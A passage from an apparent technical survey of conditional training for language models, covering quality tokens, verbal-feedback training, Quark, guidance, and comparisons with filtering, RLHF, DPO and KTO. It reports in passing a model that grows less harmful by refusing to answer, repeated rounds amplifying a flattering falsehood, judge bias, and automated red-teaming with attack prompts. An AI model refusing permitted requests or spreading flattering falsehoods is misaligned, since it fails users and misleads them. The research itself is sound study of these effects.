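For dialogue, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each answer with one of four phrases, from "Harmless and very helpful" to "Harmful", and the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on the labelled answers. They trained another version with the same judgements written as numbers, as in an earlier method called SteerLM. The share of very helpful and harmless answers rose over 20 rounds for the model trained with phrases and came close to that of a DPO model. It did not rise for the model trained with numbers, which became less harmful mainly by being less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo both labelled the training data and graded the results,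 so these gains may partly reflect the kinds of answers it tends to rate highly.

Training on free-form comments that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about summaries did not improve the model. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time and to PPO's 33% of the time. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and suspected that this made the comments too unreliable to learn from.

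### Whole comments as the condition

A year later, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* used free-form comments successfully. It introduced the feedback-conditional policy, a model that reads a comment about an answer and then writes the answer. A comment such as "correct but verbose" can express a mixed judgement that good and bad tokens cannot.

In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B first wrote eight answers to each mathematics or reasoning problem. The researchers dropped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano then wrote comments on these answers. Each training record contains a comment wrapped in special markers, followed by the problem and the answer. Training uses cross-entropy loss.

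In the online stage, the model receives a positive comment from a pool and writes an answer meant to fit it. GPT-5-nano then comments on the answer, and this new comment replaces the positive one in the training record. This is another example of hindsight relabelling. If the model is given "correct and concise" but writes an incoherent answer, it trains on that answer paired with the comment "incoherent".

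The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

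In the offline stage, learning from wrong answers and the comments on them worked slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. This agrees with the theory, which predicts no gain from wrong answers when the fit is exact. Zhang and colleagues did find a gain from relabelled failures, but their method also used extra losses and repeated sampling.

Most of the improvement came from the online stage, which brought the method level with GRPO. The comparison is fair because GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and GRPO's numerical rewards, but the lead of 0.3 points is too small to matter. The choice of settings had a much bigger effect than the choice between comments and numbers. With the researchers' default settings, in which the model takes one training step per batch of new answers instead of four, the same method scored only 35.3% on mathematics.

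Comment quality had a fairly small effect. With casual remarks like an ordinary user's, the model scored 32.8% on mathematics under the default settings, 2.5 points less than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Comments about length caused more trouble. When the pool included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter each round and the loss grew unstable, so the researchers removed such comments.

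The comments clearly affected the trained model's answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy was 68.5% after a fully positive comment and 17.1% after a fully negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, the model included code in 74.3% of its answers.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that a model trained to follow comments may also follow wrong ones. The danger is small when the developer writes the comment the model sees in use, but it grows if the comment can come from users or outside documents.

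### Learning to work without the feedback

Every method described so far needs a cue at inference time, whether a word, a phrase or a comment. Some methods from 2026 use feedback during training and teach the model to work without it afterwards.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, make the model its own teacher. The model attempts a problem, and the environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message from a program. The same model then rereads its attempt with the feedback in the prompt and recomputes the probability of each possible next token. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback:

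$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Only the student, the version without feedback, receives gradients, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback. GRPO rewards or penalizes every token in an answer equally. In this method, a token's training signal depends on how much the feedback changes the probability the model assigns to it, so an error message about division by zero mostly affects the line that caused it.

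A control token describes the answer that follows it, while feedback such as an error message describes an earlier attempt, and the model has to work out what to change.

On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. Its advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Chain of Hindsight showed a similar trend, which supports the idea that such methods depend on how well a model can learn from its prompt.

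Copying was a problem here too. Hübotter and colleagues usually gave the teacher the error message and, if the model had solved the problem in another attempt, the successful solution. When they added the failed attempt to the prompt, the teacher's new answers led to the same result as the failed attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

Written feedback is particularly useful when every attempt fails, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all score zero. In this case, *MulFeRL* (2026) collects comments on the failed attempts from a person, a simulated user or the model itself, and turns them into a training signal over several turns.

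*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has the model write a draft, receive a judge's comments and write a refined version. The model learns to produce the improvements from the original prompt alone. A separate GRPO objective trains it to use comments better, which gives it better refined answers to learn from.

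## Stronger improvement through repeated sampling and guidance

One round of training on preference pairs can at most double a response's probability. A developer can get past that limit by sampling new responses from the good-conditioned model, ranking them and training again. Another option is guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the good token during generation and leaves the trained model unchanged.

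### A second round

In the earlier example, one round changed the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. Suppose the developer now draws pairs from this new distribution and the same perfect judge ranks them. Every response faces stronger rivals than before. C's chance of beating a random rival falls from 0.90 to 0.82, B's from 0.65 to 0.445 and A's from 0.25 to 0.125. Multiplying each probability by twice the new chance gives

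$$2(0.25)(0.125) \approx 0.06, \qquad 2(0.39)(0.445) \approx 0.35, \qquad 2(0.36)(0.82) \approx 0.59.$$

C is now the most common response. These probabilities also match best-of-four sampling, because each new good response is the better of two responses that were each the better of two. After $k$ rounds the model imitates best-of-$2^k$ sampling, so if no responses repeat, its win rate against the original source is 67% after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three. If the best answer initially appears once in a thousand attempts, ten perfect rounds raise its share to 64%.

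Repetition also weakens the doubling limit's protection against bad judgements. One round could raise the flattering falsehood from 1% of answers to 2%, but five rounds could raise it to 28% and seven to 72%.

The calculation assumes that the developer discards the old records or labels them again. Otherwise the good token would also cover responses that had only beaten the original, weaker source.

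Progress is slower if the standard for a good label stays the same. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyse this case. When each response $y$ has a fixed chance $R(y)$ of success, $k$ exact rounds give

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, R(y)^k.$$

They prove that this converges to the best response the source can write. If the source initially writes that response one time in a thousand, 70 rounds are always enough to bring the success rate within 0.1 of the best possible. Russo's two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the better one needs 110 rounds to reach a 90% share. If a judge could reliably rank the two, keeping the better response from each pair would bring that share to 94% in two rounds.

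A fixed threshold is even worse, because after one exact round every response passes and a second round changes nothing. *Value as Memory* (2026), a method for training robots, therefore resets the threshold each round to a chosen percentile of the latest batch's scores.

Real rounds also use a finite number of samples. A rare good response never disappears in the formula, but a developer who draws eight responses to a prompt will probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand attempts. Russo warns that progress could stall in this way, because nothing in the procedure forces the model to try something new.

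With very short rounds, the procedure becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if the developer samples a new batch after every gradient step and trains only on the successes, each step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that directly raises the expected reward. Longer rounds reuse each batch for many steps, so they require less sampling and judging.

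### Quark's algorithm

*Quark* is the best-documented repeated version for language models. It begins with a pool of outputs from the original model, each with a reward from an automatic scorer, and then cycles through three steps:

1. **Quantization.** Sort the whole pool by reward, divide it into $K$ equal groups and assign each group its own token, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
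2. **Learning.** Train the model to write each output after its prompt and its group's token, drawing equally from all the groups.
3. **Exploration.** Put $r_K$ in front of every training prompt, sample new outputs, score them and add them to the pool.

Because the sorting is redone each time, an output can drop out of the top group as better ones are added. The sorting also pools outputs from different prompts, so the top token probably marks harmless prompts to some extent as well as good answers.

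The training objective adds a KL penalty to the usual likelihood:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_k, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty is exact at each position because it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The PPO baseline in *Quark* estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens alone, which is noisier.

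In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 large to avoid toxic text, using $K = 5$ groups and 85,000 prompts chosen to provoke such text. Google's Perspective API supplied the rewards. The researchers then sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 new prompts and counted a prompt as a failure if at least one continuation was toxic. They repeated the test on prompts for creative writing, which the model had not trained on. The table also includes GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer GPT-2 during generation using other language models. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

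| Method | Toxic probability, same kind of prompt | Perplexity | Toxic probability, creative writing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.610 | 13.0 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.050 | 91.2 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.156 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.048 | 15.5 |
| *Quark* | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.018 | 14.5 |

*Quark* beat PPO on both sets of prompts and wrote slightly more fluent text. The researchers didn't run enough random seeds to give confidence intervals, so the smaller gap, 0.035 against 0.044, may be due to chance. Perspective provided both the rewards and the test scores, which makes human ratings a useful check. On the first set of prompts, raters judged *Quark*'s text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's in another 12%. On creative writing they favoured *Quark* by 15% to 8%.

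The method also worked for sentiment. Given negative prompts, *Quark* produced positive continuations 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 18.9% for *CTRL*, which uses fixed control codes.

### Which parts of Quark matter

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and measured the results on a validation set. Toxicity here is the average of each prompt's highest score.

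| Source of new samples | Groups used for training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the best token | All five | 0.194 | 12.7 |
| Current model with random tokens | All five | 0.286 | 12.4 |
| Original GPT-2 | All five | 0.291 | 12.5 |
| Current model with the best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.9 |
| Current model, no tokens at all | Best only | 0.263 | 14.2 |

The third row is close to a single round of conditional training because the samples never improve. The toxic probability in that row was 0.183, compared with 0.035 for the full method. Sampling from the improved model therefore accounts for much of *Quark*'s success.

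Training on the best group alone reduced the toxic probability further, to 0.014, but badly damaged the writing. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The researchers suspect the model overfit to the small top group. If so, that is a practical reason to keep the bad outputs in training, even though the ideal good-conditioned distribution doesn't depend on them.

In the last row, toxicity more than doubled when the token was removed, and the paper doesn't explain why. This is puzzling because a token that is the same in every training record carries no information, so removing it should make little difference.

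The KL penalty had a small effect. Without it, the toxic probability was 0.031 and perplexity was 13.3. Estimating the penalty from single tokens, instead of computing it exactly, gave worse results on both measures than using no penalty. Using more groups reduced toxicity but slightly lowered language quality. Sampling more often for the same number of training steps had the same effects and also made the text more varied.

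Toxicity fell in all five groups during training. A token such as $r_1$ therefore marks the worst fifth of the current pool, not a fixed level of toxicity.

### The price of new judgements

In each round, a person or a scorer must judge a new batch of outputs. *Quark* sampled 16 times from 85,000 prompts, so its scorer judged about 1.4 million continuations. An automatic service can handle that many, but people would need more than 22,000 hours at a minute per continuation. Repeated sampling therefore loses much of the appeal of learning directly from a fixed set of human rankings, though it still avoids PPO's value network and clipped loss.

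Later work on language models has kept the loop but changed the labels, as in ALT's phrases and the online stage of the feedback-conditional policy. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on repeating the loop comes from robots. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied conditional training to a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Each training example contains the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before the action. The label comes from a second network trained to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, so this method also needs a learned scorer.

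In each round, the robots attempt the task, and the researchers then retrain the scorer on all the data so far and train the robot model on newly labelled actions. Two rounds increased the number of shirts folded per hour by 50%. The rate of assembling boxes fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level. PPO did much worse on the same data, but it had to learn from attempts made by other versions of the model, and it is poorly suited to that.

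Amin and colleagues started each round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's model because they found this helped avoid drift. A language model developer could do the same by using the latest model only to write the new samples.

### Guidance

Guidance needs no new judgements. It compares the probability of a response with and without the good token, and raises the ratio to a power $\gamma$:

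$$p_\gamma(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{\gamma} \propto q(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{\gamma}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the source, $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary good-conditioned model, and higher values go further in the same direction. The formula matches Brun and Sun's, so guidance at power $k$ has the same target as $k$ rounds with a fixed standard. For pairs with a perfect judge and no repeated responses, guidance is equivalent to best-of-$(\gamma+1)$ sampling, so a power of 3 is equivalent to two rounds of fresh pairs.

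A stronger variant replaces the unlabelled probability in the ratio with the probability after the bad token:

$$p_\gamma(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{p(y \mid x, \text{bad})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Under the pair rule, the logarithm of this ratio is the score that the model implicitly learns from conditional training. The formula is therefore the RLHF optimum with that score as the reward and $1/\gamma$ as the KL penalty strength. In RLHF, a developer usually has to fix the penalty before training, whereas guidance lets the developer use one trained model for every penalty strength.

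The table applies both versions to the three-response example.

| Method | A | B | C | Win rate against the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good token | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Second round of pairs | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 77% |
| Third round of pairs | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 86% |
| Good against unlabelled, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Good against unlabelled, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 79% |
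| Good against bad, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Good against bad, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 88% |

The bad token strengthens guidance because a response that almost never loses has a tiny probability after that token, and dividing by that probability gives a huge ratio. For the same reason, small errors in the probability change the ratio a lot.

The technique comes from image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) trained one network both with and without image labels, so that its two predictions could be compared at each step of turning noise into a picture. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) connected the technique to reinforcement learning in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They proved that multiplying a policy by any non-negative, increasing function of how much better an action is than average cannot lower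 the expected reward. Raising that function to a positive power keeps it non-negative and increasing, so every positive $\gamma$ gives an improvement if the model is exact.

They tested this on 24 simulated tasks in which an agent, conditioned on a goal, has to reach it. Increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 raised the average success rate on 17 tasks and lowered it on three. In one task with a robot arm and a cube, success rose from 13% to 37%. In other experiments, they labelled actions good or bad by a fixed cutoff. The probability of a good label is then always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power doesn't change it, so in theory guidance should have no effect. It still helped, perhaps because the network had learned too weak a distinction between good and bad actions and guidance strengthened it.

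*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) shows that guidance towards a single numerical label favours actions close to that number and penalises better actions as well as worse ones. With Hu and colleagues' numerical scores, stronger guidance towards 5.0 would bring answers closer to a score of 5.0, without making them as good as possible. Contrasting a high number with a low one solves this, and its target is exactly the KL-regularised optimum under certain assumptions about the labels. The resulting method outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods on 26 simulated tasks.

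### Guidance one token at a time

A language model cannot apply these formulas to whole responses, because it would have to add up the weights of every possible response. Instead, a program runs the model twice at each position, with and without the good token, and combines the results:

$$\log \tilde p(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma\big[\log p(y_t \mid x, \text{good}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \text{constant}$$

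*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) introduced this form for ordinary prompts. It is easy to implement because a developer can leave out part of a language model's prompt. But a model fine-tuned only on records with control tokens may perform badly without one, so a developer who plans to use guidance should leave some records unlabelled. Frans and colleagues dropped the label 10% of the time.

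The result differs from the whole-response formula because the constant depends on the text so far. For each next token, the program in effect averages the chance that a response continuing this way is good, then raises that average to the power $\gamma$. The exact method would raise each complete response's chance to the power $\gamma$ before averaging. The two methods agree only when $\gamma$ is 1 or when all the continuations are equally good.

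Suppose a response can open in two equally likely ways. The first opening leads to an answer with a 50% chance of being good. The second leads half the time to an answer with a 90% chance and half the time to one with a 10% chance. Both openings average 50%, so token-by-token guidance picks each half the time at any power. With $\gamma = 2$, the exact method would choose the second opening 62% of the time, because guidance can later steer towards the better ending. 74% of its answers would be good, compared with 70% for token-by-token guidance and 66% for the good token alone.

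Rare tokens cause a different problem. If a token's probability is 0.0001 without the good token and 0.001 with it, a power of 3 raises its weight to 0.1, even though the original estimates may have been mostly noise. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that have low probability under the normal prompt. This departs from the probabilistic formula but works well in practice.

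GeDi and DExperts show that this kind of guidance can make text much less fluent. Both contrast models of wanted and unwanted text at every token. GeDi cut GPT-2's toxic probability from 0.520 to 0.217 but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 60.0. *Quark* achieved a much larger reduction with almost no loss of fluency. Because GeDi and DExperts steer GPT-2 with separate models, a single model trained on both the good and bad tokens might do better.

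Guidance is still uncommon in language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). The paper applies the contrast used in guidance to reinforcement learning, to decide how much credit each token deserves. Guidance also runs the model twice per token, so it adds compute every time the model generates text, whereas extra training rounds add compute only during training.

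Image and robot models use guidance more readily. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained one module on preferred images and another on rejected ones, and improved an image generator by adding the difference between their predictions. *ROVE* (2026) steers a humanoid robot from the prediction for bad actions towards the prediction for good ones. Amin and colleagues also tried guidance, but warn that strong guidance can push a robot into extreme, aggressive movements. They found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold for a positive label.

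Setting the threshold too high can lower the average reward, as Russo illustrates with 100 options. One reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but vary widely. The reliable option clears a fairly high threshold far more often than the others, so conditioning favours it and the average reward rises. If the threshold is too high, conditioning favours erratic options that occasionally score very high, and the average reward falls below its starting value. With ranked text, the erratic options would be answers that judges disagree about, so a very strict good token could favour answers that a few judges love over ones that nearly all of them like.

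## Results beside filtering, RLHF and DPO

Korbak and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of conditional training with other uses of the same labels. They pretrained 124-million-parameter models, built to the 2019 GPT-2 small design, with automatically scored text on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the Python style guide.

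### Five alternatives to ordinary pretraining

The five methods differ in what they do with badly scored text:

| Method | Treatment of bad text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Trains on it after the bad token |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others to reach the same number of tokens |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens by maximising $\alpha \log(1 - \pi)$ for each one |
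| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's log-probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, so segments with a low reward $R$ count for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a predicted reward at each token |

Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and graded them with the scorers that had produced the labels. They measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, or from OpenAI's Codex model on the code task. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method beats it on one of these measures while at least matching it on the other.

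Samples from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on the classifier. Conditional training reduced this about 13-fold, to 0.0011, and reduced the worst samples' scores by a similar factor. It was the only method on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks.

Filtering came closest to matching conditional training, and beat it on code style. But on code style and personal information, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method. The two regression methods reduced undesirable text only slightly and still lowered general ability a lot. Unlikelihood training did well on toxicity and poorly on the other two tasks.

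Some of conditional training's lead over filtering may come from the size of the labelled units, because it labelled single sentences and lines of code while filtering removed whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows that unit size matters for filtering too. When researchers filtered out medical text token by token, they could later train the model to control its behaviour on medical questions at least as well as they could an unfiltered model, but models trained on data filtered by document generalised poorly.

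Korbak and colleagues point out that the KL measure also favours models trained like GPT-3, so they ran ordinary benchmarks as well. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, conditional training gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary pretraining in both text tasks. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, it came closer to ordinary pretraining's scores than any other method.

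Code was the exception. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model's programs work, conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a style checker doesn't test whether a program is correct.

### Attacks on the pretrained models

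For the red-teaming test, InstructGPT generated prompts to provoke bad outputs. In each of ten rounds, it received four earlier prompts, with more successful ones more likely to be chosen, and generated 20 more. Models trained with conditional training or filtering generally resisted these prompts best. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information.

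Unlikelihood training produced by far the most robust model on toxicity, but the least robust on personal information. For every method, the attacks were still getting more effective in the tenth round, so an attacker who kept going would presumably have had more success.

### Labels throughout pretraining or only at the end

Most developers start from a model someone else pretrained. To see what they lose by adding labels late, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used labels only for the rest.

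The average score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Pretraining with labels also did clearly better on toxicity. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to leak as much personal information as a fine-tuned model leaked after one.

These comparisons vary both the amount of labelled text and when it appears, so they don't show that early labels are better than the same number of late ones. Even the last tenth is more than the 0.1% to 1.6% of the pretraining budget used by the fine-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite.

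The study also provides little evidence about RLHF. Its researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the fine-tuning stage, but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised methods. Two other papers provide better evidence on PPO. In *Chain of Hindsight*, human raters judged conditional training and RLHF to be about equal. *Quark* beat PPO on toxicity, helped by repeated sampling.

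Google tried a limited form of labelled pretraining in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to Korbak and colleagues, this gave good results on toxicity.

### Is the bad text worth keeping?

Conditional training is less efficient than filtering if the bad text teaches the model nothing useful, but later studies suggest that it does teach something. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that, after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, a model trained only on the safest part of the data was easier to attack than one trained on all of it. The researchers think this is probably because the first model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned to handle them.

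A model can learn from bad text without learning to write it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object that control tokens still train a model to produce the bad outputs. They instead keep toxic passages in the context but exclude them from the ordinary loss, so the model uses them only to predict the harmless text that follows. A second version also penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability.

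Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about four billion tokens, 5% of them from Reddit documents containing toxic language. A classifier marked the toxic sentences. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, both versions of their method made toxic comments easier to distinguish in the model's internal representations and led the model to produce much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. The experiment did not include control tokens, so it isn't clear which method would work better.

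*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) replaces the label with first-person reflections inserted in the middle of pretraining documents. These reflections can convey more than a good or bad token, but another model or a person has to write them.

### Conditional training against DPO

The results are less favourable on larger models and human preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional training with DPO, the offline variant of PPO with rewards of +1 and −1, and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration). They used Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and first-generation Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion, all from 2023. SLiC trains the model on preference pairs until the winner is more probable than the loser by a set margin, while a second loss keeps the model close to its fine-tuning data.

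GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, of the kind developers would normally use as a fine-tuning target. Humans wrote many of the reference answers, so even a 50% win rate was hard to reach.

Ethayarajh and colleagues plotted the win rates by model size and tested the differences. Up to 12 billion parameters, no method was significantly better than the others, and none reached 50%. Up to 7 billion, preference training of any kind added virtually nothing to ordinary fine-tuning. At 13 and 30 billion, DPO and offline PPO reached at least 50% and were significantly better than conditional training and SLiC. Conditional training and SLiC stayed below 50% at every size.

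Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss. They call a loss "human-aware" if it values a response relative to a reference point:

$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $l(y)$ is a scaling factor, $Q$ is a distribution over responses that sets the reference point, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and flattens out for large gains. The form comes from prospect theory in behavioural economics, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the reference point is the score of the losing response.

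Conditional training doesn't fit this definition, because its loss uses the log-probability of a response rather than the change in log-probability from the reference model. The loss would fit only if $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ equalled the reference point for every response. Since each prompt has only one reference point, the reference model would have to assign the same probability to every response to that prompt.

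The experiment gives this explanation only limited support, because it includes just two methods of each kind. But it counts against the simpler explanation that DPO wins because it compares the two responses directly. SLiC also compares them directly and did about as badly as conditional training, while offline PPO treats each response separately and did well.

The learning rate may also have put conditional training at a disadvantage. All the methods used DPO's default, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give as $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for models of about 8 billion parameters. They found that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and that their method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a rate of $10^{-5}$ for conditional training and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for their DPO stage. A model that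 has to learn the meaning of new tokens may well need the higher rate.

KTO also trains on good and bad labels, but with a different loss. Training maximises a quantity to which each good response contributes $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ and each bad one $\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$, where $r$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $z_0$ is an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the reference. This makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Examples where $r - z_0$ is already extreme, some of which are mislabelled, have little effect on training.

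With these labels, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Hired raters preferred answers from Mistral-7B trained with KTO to the dataset's answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not include conditional training in that test, but KTO's success makes it hard to attribute conditional training's weak results to the labels.

### What a contrastive loss adds

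Some methods keep the quality label in the prompt but replace cross-entropy with a preference loss. In the example of why ice floats, conditional training lowers the probability of "Ice sinks" after the good token only indirectly, by making other answers more likely. A contrastive preference loss puts both answers after the good token and raises the probability of the better one relative to "Ice sinks".

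It also makes ignoring the token expensive. With cross-entropy, ignoring the good and bad tokens costs at most about 0.19 nats per response in the ideal pair example. Now suppose that each preference pair appears twice in the training set of a DPO model, once with the good condition and the original order, and once with the bad condition and the order reversed. A model that ignores the condition gives the pair the same score difference $s$ both times, so its average loss is

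$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(s) + \log \sigma(-s)\big] \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

An untrained model has a loss of 0.69 because it is identical to the reference, so $s$ is zero. The model can lower the loss only by using the condition. If it learns a difference of 3 in the right direction each time, the loss falls to 0.05.

The contrastive loss can also more than double a response's probability. However, it needs a reference model and paired data, and it has some of DPO's tendency to drift towards responses that nobody has judged.

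### Reward-augmented data for DPO

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this doubled dataset with numerical scores in place of the good and bad conditions. The method is motivated by a fault in DPO, which pushes down a response that scores 8 when the other scores 9, although it is nearly as good. DPO also reinforces a response that scores 1 when the other scores 0, although it is terrible.

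They therefore add an instruction to "generate responses of score $g$" and define the reward as closeness to the requested score:

$$R(x, y, g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Each preference pair is turned into two training pairs. The first response is preferred when the prompt specifies a score of $g = 9$, and the second is preferred when it specifies $g = 8$. At inference, the score in the prompt is set to the maximum, 10.

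The labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to general instructions. The models date from 2024, and SPPO is a version of Gemma 2 that had already been trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with score conditions | Score conditions, half the pairs |
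|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 53.1% |
| SPPO | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% | not reported |

The last column uses half the pairs, each with two conditions, so the dataset is the original size. Its results show that the method doesn't work just by doubling the data. The method also doesn't need numerical grades. Qwen2 reached 32.6% when the researchers replaced GPT-4's scores with the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO.

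Gains were much smaller on six academic benchmarks, which don't depend on a judge's preferences. Compared with ordinary DPO, the average score rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points on four models and fell by 0.3 on Mistral-7B. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be in qualities that language model judges score highly.

The reversed pairs matter most when the labels are poor. Using a weak reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 41.8% with DPO, 44.7% with conditions for the better responses only, and 48.2% with conditions for both the better and the worse responses. With a much stronger reward model, conditions for the better responses alone reached 48.7%. A weak reward model more often marks a good response as the worse one, and the reversed pair keeps the language model from unlearning that response.

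They also compared their method with SteerLM and Directional Preference Alignment, which both fine-tune a model on responses labelled with scores for several qualities. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same dataset, and the contrastive method had the best win rate. This is more direct evidence for the contrastive loss than their comparison with *OpenChat*'s method, which scored 17.5% while their best model scored 56.6%. Both methods in that comparison started from the same model, but their best model was trained on the starting model's own graded responses.

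### Separate tokens for separate qualities

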